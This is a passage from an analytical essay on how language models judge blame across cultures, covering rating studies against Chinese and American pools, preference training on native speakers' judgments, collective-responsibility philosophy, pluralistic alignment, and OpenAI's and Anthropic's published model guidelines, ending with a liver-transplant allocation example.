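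Much of the tilt toward the Chinese ratings probably arises because the models rarely give low ratings. Only 6% to 16% of their ratings were 1 or 2, depending on the model. The American pool gave 213 of the images an average of 2 or less, and the models rated those images that low only 10% to 24% of the time. A rater that gave everything 3.5, with no information about either culture, would seem to share Chinese judgments whenever the Chinese pool was more generous. The same rater would have seemed to share American judgments if the Americans had rated the lunch 4 and the Chinese had rated it 2.

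Lee and colleagues argue that the habit isn't the whole explanation. On the Chinese images, T averaged about −0.35, and telling the models to answer as Americans only brought it to −0.20, with five of the six models still leaning towards the Chinese ratings. But even the most effective American personas gave low ratings to only 22% to 27% of the images that Americans had rated low, so the habit largely persisted and could still explain the remaining tilt.

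Stronger evidence for their view is that every model's ratings also correlated better with the Chinese pool's than with the American pool's. Adding the same amount to every rating would not change a correlation, but avoiding the bottom of the scale could, because it hides the differences between images Americans disliked and images they found acceptable.

Showing the models five example ratings didn't help. T on the Chinese images moved slightly further towards the Chinese pool, to between −0.40 and −0.44, and it hardly mattered whether the examples came from American or Chinese raters.

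The same mistake is possible with blame. In Lee and Holyoak's study, Koreans held the factory owner's grandson more responsible than Americans did. A model that avoids blaming anyone would be closer to the American average, so it could seem to have an American notion of family guilt. The same model would seem Korean if it were tested on an offence that Koreans judged more leniently. A fair test needs some cases that Koreans judge more harshly, some that Americans judge more harshly, and some that both condemn.

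### A yardstick and a source of training

The choice of evaluators affects a model's score and, when their judgments are used for training, its answers. In the invented example, a model that always answers "not responsible" agrees with 70% of raters in the first society, 30% in the second and 62% in the combined 80-to-20 pool. Training on the combined pool's judgments would teach the model that the family is not responsible, and training can make an imbalance in the examples larger.

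In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) studied the second role. They collected 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, on topics such as proverbs, social norms and everyday knowledge. Native speakers rated nine models' answers from 1 to 10. For each question, the researchers paired the highest- and lowest-rated answers for preference training. The table shows four models' average scores on separate test questions, before and after training.

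| Model | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.5 → 6.9 | 5.3 → 5.8 | 5.1 → 5.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8 → 4.9 | 3.3 → 3.9 | 2.6 → 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.3 → 7.6 | 4.6 → 5.1 | 3.8 → 4.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.5 → 3.6 | 2.1 → 2.4 | 2.3 → 2.3 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that this training improves models that already contain knowledge of a culture and does little for weak ones. Mistral's small gains fit that conclusion, but Llama started almost as low in Chinese and improved more than any other model.

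To see whether the source of the preferences mattered, they also trained the models on larger, general-purpose preference sets translated from English. In Chinese, Llama reached 4.2 with one of these sets, compared with 4.9 with the native speakers' preferences. In Arabic, the two kinds of training worked equally well for Llama. Some of the improvement may therefore come from any preference training in the language, whoever supplied the preferences.

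The main pool consisted of two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese people. Other native speakers who rated a sample of the answers largely agreed with them. That is reassuring for questions about what a proverb means, but less so for questions such as whether a thief's parents share his guilt. Two Chinese raters could agree about that and both be in a minority in China, and training would then teach the model their view as if it were the Chinese one.

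Another problem is that the training and test data came from the same people. GPT-4o scored the models by comparing their answers with human reference answers from the same collection, so higher scores partly show that the models had learned to give the kind of answers found in it. The trained models also did better on most parts of two benchmarks by other researchers, which suggests that they learned something more general, but neither benchmark tests judgments of blame.

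Developers increasingly use models as judges, to score other models and to provide feedback in training. Lee and colleagues point out that a judge's cultural bias can then pass into the next model. A tendency to avoid low ratings could spread in the same way.

### Separate ratings and their costs

The simplest remedy is to keep each rater's answer instead of publishing only the majority label. UniMoral, D3CODE and the study by Taubenfeld and colleagues do this. Researchers can then compare the model's answers with the full spread of opinion. A model that never blames the family differs from the first society's rate by 30 percentage points and from the second's by 70. The label "not responsible" does not show this difference.

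Individual ratings are much more useful with information about the raters, but collecting it can put them at risk. Davani and colleagues set no recruitment quotas for non-binary people because disclosing that identity is unsafe in many countries, and they did not ask about sexual orientation. They also left out divisions that matter only in some regions, such as caste, so nobody can use their data to check whether ratings differ between those groups.

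Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a model's agreement with each pool separately, which requires enough raters in every pool. With 20 raters from the second society, the 95% margin of error around its 70% rate is about 20 percentage points. Halving that margin takes about 80 raters. Getting 80 judgments on each of the 12 versions of the bookkeeper's story in ten societies would take 9,600 judgments. At a minute each and the $13 an hour that Kumar and Jurgens paid, wages would total only about $2,100. Finding the raters can be harder. Davani and colleagues wanted at least 100 from each country and fell short in South Korea and Qatar.

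Another option is to weight the groups, but someone has to choose the weights. Counting the two societies equally gives a rate of 50% and no majority. Weighting them by population would produce the label "responsible" if the second society were larger.

Separate ratings are also harder to use in training than in a test. If the same story is labeled "responsible" by one pool and "not responsible" by another, a model will probably learn the more common answer unless each example shows which pool its label came from. Developers could attach the country to each training example, but the model would then also need the user's country, which a question in Spanish or Arabic doesn't reveal.

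## What a model ought to aim for when societies disagree about blame

A survey showing that most people in a country think a thief's parents share the blame doesn't establish that the parents do. Koreans held the grandson in Lee and Holyoak's story more responsible than Americans did. A model could aim for the midpoint between the two groups' averages, but the midpoint is no more likely to be right than either average.

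Majority opinion can still be evidence. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if people judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, their majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. If each of 101 people has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each has only a 40% chance, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and surveying more people would make it even less likely to be right. The theorem also assumes that people judge independently, but people in one society learn their views of family and fault from one another.

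Local opinion can also change what someone ought to do. If the clients expect the thief's parents to visit, staying away will hurt the clients, which gives the parents a reason to go that they might not have elsewhere. The moral relativist Gilbert Harman went further, arguing in 1975 that a judgment about what someone ought to do holds only relative to an agreement among the people concerned. If he is right, a model that matches the local standard gives the correct answer and not just a popular one. But it would still have to work out which agreement applies when a mother in Seoul writes to clients in Chicago.

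Developers have at least four options. They could build a model that matches the user's society, applies one standard everywhere, presents the range of reasonable views, or takes different approaches to different tasks.

### Matching the user's society

The best argument for matching comes from P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*, which treats blame as part of people's relationships. People resent an injury because it seems to show ill will or indifference, and usually stop when they learn it was an accident. But what counts as indifference depends partly on what people expect of each other. If the clients think a decent family would come and apologise, parents who stay at home will seem not to care. A model that told the mother she owed nobody anything would be applying another society's expectations, and she would bear the consequences. Strawson acknowledged that his account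 partly reflected his own culture, though he doubted any human society could do without some form of these attitudes.

The model is not the one owed an apology, which is a reason for it to defer to the people involved. But the clients and the parents may disagree with most people in their country. A model that presents the majority Korean view to a Korean father as fact does not help him if he is one of the many who disagree.

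More seriously, some widely held judgments excuse abuse. In the World Values Survey, 91% of New Zealanders said it is never justifiable for a man to beat his wife, compared with 23% of people in Tajikistan. If a model's answers matched opinion in Tajikistan, some abused women using it would read that the beating might be justified.

Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), tested whether models further from Western opinion also conflict more with human rights. They put questions from the survey to five models, all now old, without naming a country. For each model, they ranked countries by how closely people's answers matched the model's, and measured how strongly that ranking favoured Western countries. Three language models then judged whether each answer violated any article of the Universal Declaration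 of Human Rights or of three regional charters, and an answer counted as a violation if at least two of them judged it to be one.

| Model | Correlation with being a Western country | Universal Declaration | Southeast Asian declaration | Arab charter | African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Llama 3 | 0.23 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
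| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 15.6% |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 15.2% |

The last four columns give the share of answers that violated each document. A "violation" here is an opinion, such as agreeing that a man who can't father children isn't a real man.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less Western models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights. Under the Universal Declaration, this is true only in comparison with GPT-4, which had 2.1 percentage points fewer violations than Qwen and 3.7 fewer than BLOOM. GPT-3.5, the most Western model by this measure, did about as badly as Qwen, and Llama 3 did worse. GPT-3.5 also had more violations than BLOOM under each of the three regional documents, and the most of any model under the Southeast Asian declaration.

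The differences are also small for such a rough measure. The published percentages for individual rights differ in steps of about 0.3 points, which suggests that each model gave some 350 answers. The gap between BLOOM and GPT-4 would then be about 13 answers. Zhou and colleagues checked 150 answers by hand and found that the judging models had misclassified about 9% of them. The judges, GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM, were also three of the five models being judged.

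The study is therefore weak evidence that cultural match and human rights generally conflict. None of the models was meant to match a particular society, and none of the rights themes covers whether relatives share guilt. The survey figures on wife-beating are a better reason for concern, because a model that matched them perfectly would repeat a judgment that endangers people.

Supporters of matching can reply that a model should follow local expectations only within limits. For example, it could adopt a local view of who should visit whom after a theft but reject local excuses for violence. That reply is sensible, but the limits have to come from a standard that doesn't vary with the user's society.

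### One standard everywhere

A model should give the same answer in every language when asked whether a court may imprison a bookkeeper's parents for his theft. A common standard protects innocent people equally everywhere, including where most of their neighbours would punish them.

International law sets a standard for some cases. Article 33 of the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 bans collective penalties and forbids punishing protected persons for offences they have "not personally committed". Protected persons are mainly civilians in the hands of an enemy or an occupying power. For example, an occupying army may not fine a whole village because one resident attacked a soldier.

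The article doesn't cover an ordinary theft in peacetime, but the principle of personal criminal liability leads to a similar result. It allows a court to convict people only for their own part in a crime, though that part can be indirect. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, covers people who order or assist a crime, and commanders who culpably fail to stop their subordinates. A court could convict the bookkeeper's mother if she helped him hide the money, but not just because she is his mother.

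A model that refuses to endorse punishing the innocent isn't imposing an idea that only Western societies hold. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights allows punishment only for the offender. Deuteronomy forbids putting parents to death for their children's crimes, and the Quran teaches that nobody bears another person's burden. Practice has often been different, as the rules of vengeance between clans show.

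These rules restrict punishment, which is hardship that an authority imposes on someone for an offence. They don't settle what else the parents should do or feel:

- Compensation makes good the victims' loss, and the person who pays it need not be guilty. Many legal systems make employers pay for harm that their employees do at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. A society that expected the parents to contribute would be treating them differently from most legal systems, but it would not necessarily be punishing them.
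- An apology need not admit fault, as when heads of government apologise for what their predecessors did.
- Shame is a feeling, so no rule about punishment can decide whether the mother should have it. The rules do bear on an official who parades her through the town as a penalty.

The boundary depends on what happens to the parents, not on what people call it. If the authorities take a house worth ten times what the son stole and call it compensation, they are still punishing the parents.

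Philosophers who disagree about collective responsibility often draw a similar distinction between answering for a wrong and being guilty of it. Joel Feinberg argued in 1968 that liability can pass from one person to another but fault cannot. He thought making a whole group liable could be reasonable if its members were already closely bound together, could control one another and knew the rule in advance. Karl Jaspers, writing about Germany just after the Second World War, held that all citizens have to bear the political consequences of what their state did, but that it made no sense to call a whole people criminal. Hannah Arendt likewise accepted that people can be politically responsible for things they didn't do, but insisted that guilt is always personal.

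Others think that members can share blame. In *Sharing Responsibility* (1992), Larry May argued that people who hold racist attitudes share responsibility for racist attacks in their community, because such attitudes make attacks more likely. This kind of blame depends on what the members themselves think and do, so it could apply to parents who taught their son that cheating clients is clever, but not to parents who taught him to be honest. Kinship alone is a poor reason for blame on any of these accounts, and a model can fairly tell the mother so in any language.

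The main objection to a common standard is that whoever writes it may mistake their own society's values for everyone's. An analysis in Lawfare raises this objection to Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. It calls the document aggressively "WEIRD" because its core values include privacy, self-determination and individual wellbeing, with the independent individual as the basic unit of moral concern. A model trained on such values might have good reasons to reject the idea that a wrongdoer's family shares the guilt, but it might also dismiss family duty without good reason.

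OpenAI has tried to broaden its own standard by surveying more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave (*Collective alignment*, 2025). Respondents largely agreed with OpenAI's existing rules, and OpenAI changed some rules where they didn't. But people who agree that a model should be fair may still disagree about whether fairness requires the parents to repay the clients. Because the sample was spread over many countries, it also included few people from most of them.

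A better answer to the objection is to keep the common standard narrow. "Don't punish people for what others did" has support in many traditions, while "adults owe nothing for their relatives' conduct" has much less. A model can also apply one standard consistently and reach different answers where the facts differ. Under Feinberg's conditions, liability might be reasonable for kin who live together in a village and supervise one another's dealings, but not for the parents of an adult who works in a distant city.

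### Presenting the range of reasonable views

A shared rule against punishing the innocent doesn't settle whether the mother should apologise. A model could describe what reasonable people think about that and leave the decision to her. John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that free and well-informed people will go on disagreeing about morality, partly because they weigh the same considerations differently and have had different experiences. Developers also have a reason for restraint that individual advisers don't, because a model that gives millions of people the same opinion could make their views of family duty more alike.

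"Pluralism" can mean several things, however. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three. An Overton-pluralistic model gives the whole range of reasonable answers in one reply. A steerable model answers from a particular point of view when someone asks it to. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as people in some population do. Formally, it should satisfy

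$$P(\text{model answers } y \mid x) = \text{share of the population that answers } y \text{ to } x$$

for every question *x* and answer *y*.

Suppose that 70% of people in a society think the parents are blameless and 30% think they share the blame. An Overton-pluralistic model presents both positions to every user. A steerable model can be directed to answer from either one. A distributionally pluralistic model picks its answer at random in proportion to public opinion, so it tells about 70 of every 100 mothers that they are blameless and the rest that they aren't. This would be useful for simulating a survey but terrible for giving advice.

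Even the Overton version needs a way to decide which questions are open. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes one in a benchmark of 4,750 questions and answers in 14 languages. Annotators first decide whether an issue is global or regional, then classify it as consensus if law, science or ethical convention provides an accepted standard, or as pluralism if no single standard applies.

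For a consensus issue, the annotators check that the answer holds to the accepted position and does not excuse misconduct or steer the reader by leaving things out. For a pluralism issue, they check that it respects local law and feeling and does not omit important viewpoints or push one side. Every answer must also pass a sentence-by-sentence check for problems such as invented facts, insults and dangerous advice.

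How annotators first classify an issue can determine how an answer is judged. For example, "The parents share the blame" matches the accepted position if they class the issue as a regional consensus that families share guilt, but fails as one-sided if they class it as a pluralism issue. A regional consensus can also be wrong, just as a majority can, because the test for consensus is largely whether people agree.

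To illustrate how much people disagree, Chen and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro judge 500 answers as people from ten national backgrounds. The Arab and German personas agreed on fewer than 70% of the answers, as did the French and Russian personas. But these judgments reflect one model's assumptions about each group, so they show little about how often real people would disagree.

Presenting "the reasonable views" requires a moral judgment about which views are reasonable, and critics can say that it hides this judgment. But judging a view reasonable is less controversial than judging it correct, and people can inspect and dispute the list. Another criticism is that a balanced survey of opinion is little use to someone who has to act soon. A good reply to the mother would start with what the reasonable views share, which is that she didn't steal anything and nobody should punish her for the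 theft. It would then explain why some families apologise anyway and ask what she hopes an apology would achieve.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the October version of its public rules for model behaviour, took a similar approach. It told models to generally present laws, norms and cultural perspectives "without taking a stance" on moral questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal. For fundamental human rights violations such as genocide and slavery, it told them to "clearly state these are wrong".

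One of its examples concerns the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. The approved answer explains why communities value jirgas and mentions human rights criticisms of some rulings. OpenAI rejected an answer saying that modern courts should probably replace jirgas. In another example, a user asks whether to leave her boyfriend, and the approved answer helps her think about it without deciding for her. By analogy, a model following these rules would oppose jailing the bookkeeper's parents but let them decide whether to apologize.

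The same rules limited how far a model could match its user's culture. A developer could tell the model to argue from a particular viewpoint, so a family counselling service in Seoul could have asked for a traditional Korean one. In ChatGPT, however, OpenAI committed not to let localisation override any rule above the weakest level, except to comply with the law. Neutrality on moral questions was one level higher, so ChatGPT was not supposed to adopt a Korean view of family guilt merely because the user was in Korea.

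OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) gives reasons for this restraint. Models often face questions with "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree", and greater intelligence doesn't by itself determine how to weigh competing values. OpenAI also did not want to be "adjudicating morality" by training models to obey or ignore instructions according to its own view of what is good for society.

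OpenAI replaced the 2025 rules on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human values so that they can "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version also has a default of following relevant social norms. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares the two versions and finds them similar in philosophy, with the most basic commitments unchanged. The default on social norms could still matter for blame, because a model has to decide whose norm is relevant when the parents' neighbours expect an apology and the clients would find one insulting.

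Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) relies more on character than on rules. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Anthropic hopes people "across ethical traditions" would recognise Claude as "nuanced, sensible, open-minded, and culturally savvy". This is a demanding test, but some answers might pass it. A Korean and an American could both accept a reply that clears the mother of blame, takes her sense of duty seriously and explains how the clients might receive a letter.

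A model that understands a custom still has to decide when to follow it. Anthropic leaves more of that decision to Claude's judgment, which lets Claude adapt to an unusual family but makes its behaviour harder to predict across languages. Explicit rules are easier to check. Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and both companies acknowledge that the models sometimes behave differently.

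### Letting the task decide

Much of the conflict between these targets arises because people ask models different kinds of questions. Someone may want to know what a society thinks, what to do about a problem of their own, or how an institution should treat a person. A model should follow public opinion closely when describing what a society thinks, but often should not when judging how an institution should treat someone.

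| Task | Example | Should the answer change with the society? | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a norm | Do people here expect a thief's parents to repay his victims? | Yes | Surveys of people there, including how far they disagree |
| Advise a person | Should I write to the clients? | Often | Her aims and values, and how the clients are likely to respond |
| Decide a case | Should the bank close the parents' account because of the theft? | Only if relevant laws or facts differ | Published rules, equal treatment and reasons the parents can challenge |

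This target uses each of the other targets where it works best. Distributional pluralism suits descriptions, because a model asked about Korean opinion should report that Koreans' answers vary. A model giving advice needs local knowledge and often a range of views. A model making decisions needs a common standard, at least within one institution, since the parents could reasonably object if the bank closed their account only because a clerk had typed the question in Korean.

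Distinguishing between deciding cases and describing opinion would also change how researchers interpret some existing results. The tests on Reddit dilemmas asked models for a verdict, which is closest to deciding a case, and changing the language sometimes reversed the verdict. If the facts stay the same, such reversals are a fault in a model that decides cases, even if they bring it closer to local opinion. If a model is describing opinion, giving the same answer in different languages could be a fault, provided the question asks about local opinion.

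The weakness of this approach is that real requests mix the tasks. When a mother asks what people in Busan expect of a thief's family, she probably wants to know what to do, and she may take a description as an instruction. A model can reduce that risk by separating the two, for example by telling her that many families would visit the clients, but that this custom doesn't make her guilty.

Naming the task also doesn't determine which rule to apply. An institution can often supply the rule, and people can then debate it and appeal against it, which they can't do with whatever notion of blame a model picked up in training. But an institution's rule can be unjust. If a village council asks a model to calculate fines for a thief's innocent relatives, the ban on punishing people for others' offences should take priority over the council's rule. The task-based target is the most defensible of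 the four, but only if it includes that limit.

### A patient whose drinking made him ill

The bookkeeper's parents are a relatively easy case for a common standard because they did nothing wrong. A harder case is two patients who need the same donor liver, a man who drank heavily for years and someone who never drank. The man contributed to his illness, so a ban on punishing people for others' acts doesn't protect him.

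Matching public opinion could disadvantage a patient with a harmful habit. Participants in the transplant study were largely Western, and most favoured the patient without the habit, so a model that matched them would be harsher on the other patient than most of the models tested were.

Philosophers have no agreed standard to replace opinion. Luck egalitarians, such as G. A. Cohen and Richard Arneson, have argued that justice requires compensating people for bad luck but not for the results of their own choices, which suggests giving the liver to the other patient. Elizabeth Anderson objected in 1999 that such a rule would mean abandoning people in desperate need because they had been careless. It seems to imply that an ambulance crew could leave a reckless driver to die. Luck egalitarians can reply that compassion should sometimes outweigh justice, but compassion doesn't help choose between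 two dying patients who need the same liver.

Sceptics about desert deny that the man's past counts against him at all. Galen Strawson, P. F. Strawson's son, argued that people act as they do because of the way they are, so to be ultimately responsible for their actions they would have to be ultimately responsible for the way they are. They would need to have chosen their character, but they would have made that choice because of an earlier character, which they would also need to have chosen. Since the series has to start with something they didn't choose, he concluded that nobody is ultimately responsible for anything.

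Derk Pereboom similarly denies that anyone deserves to suffer just because they knowingly did wrong, though he accepts blame that aims to protect people, repair relationships or help wrongdoers improve. If the sceptics about desert are right, the surveys record a mistake that most people in every society make, and no choice of baseline will correct it.

P. F. Strawson thought that people could not, and need not, stop holding one another responsible because of a general theory. They already excuse particular people for ordinary reasons, such as ignorance or compulsion. These reasons matter for the patient too, because he may have been addicted before he understood the danger. A hospital would struggle to measure how free each patient's choices were. That is a strong practical reason not to rank patients by fault, and people can accept it whether or not they believe in desert.

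Presenting the range of views would help a committee writing the hospital's policy, but not a surgeon who has one liver and a few hours. If a model told the surgeon only that luck egalitarians and their critics disagree, the surgeon would still have to choose.

Under the task-based target, the right answer depends on the question. If a user asks what people in the patient's country think, the model should report that many would count his drinking against him, provided surveys there show this. If the patient asks whether he deserves a transplant, he mainly needs to know whether he is eligible, how to stop drinking and who can help. The model doesn't have to say whether he is guilty, but it should not deny that drinking contributed to his illness.

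A model that helps a hospital allocate livers should apply the hospital's published criteria the same way in every language. It may count a patient's drinking as evidence about how well the transplant will work, but it should not lower his priority again because he was at fault. If two patients still rank equally and the hospital has no rule for breaking ties, the model should report the tie to the people responsible for the decision.
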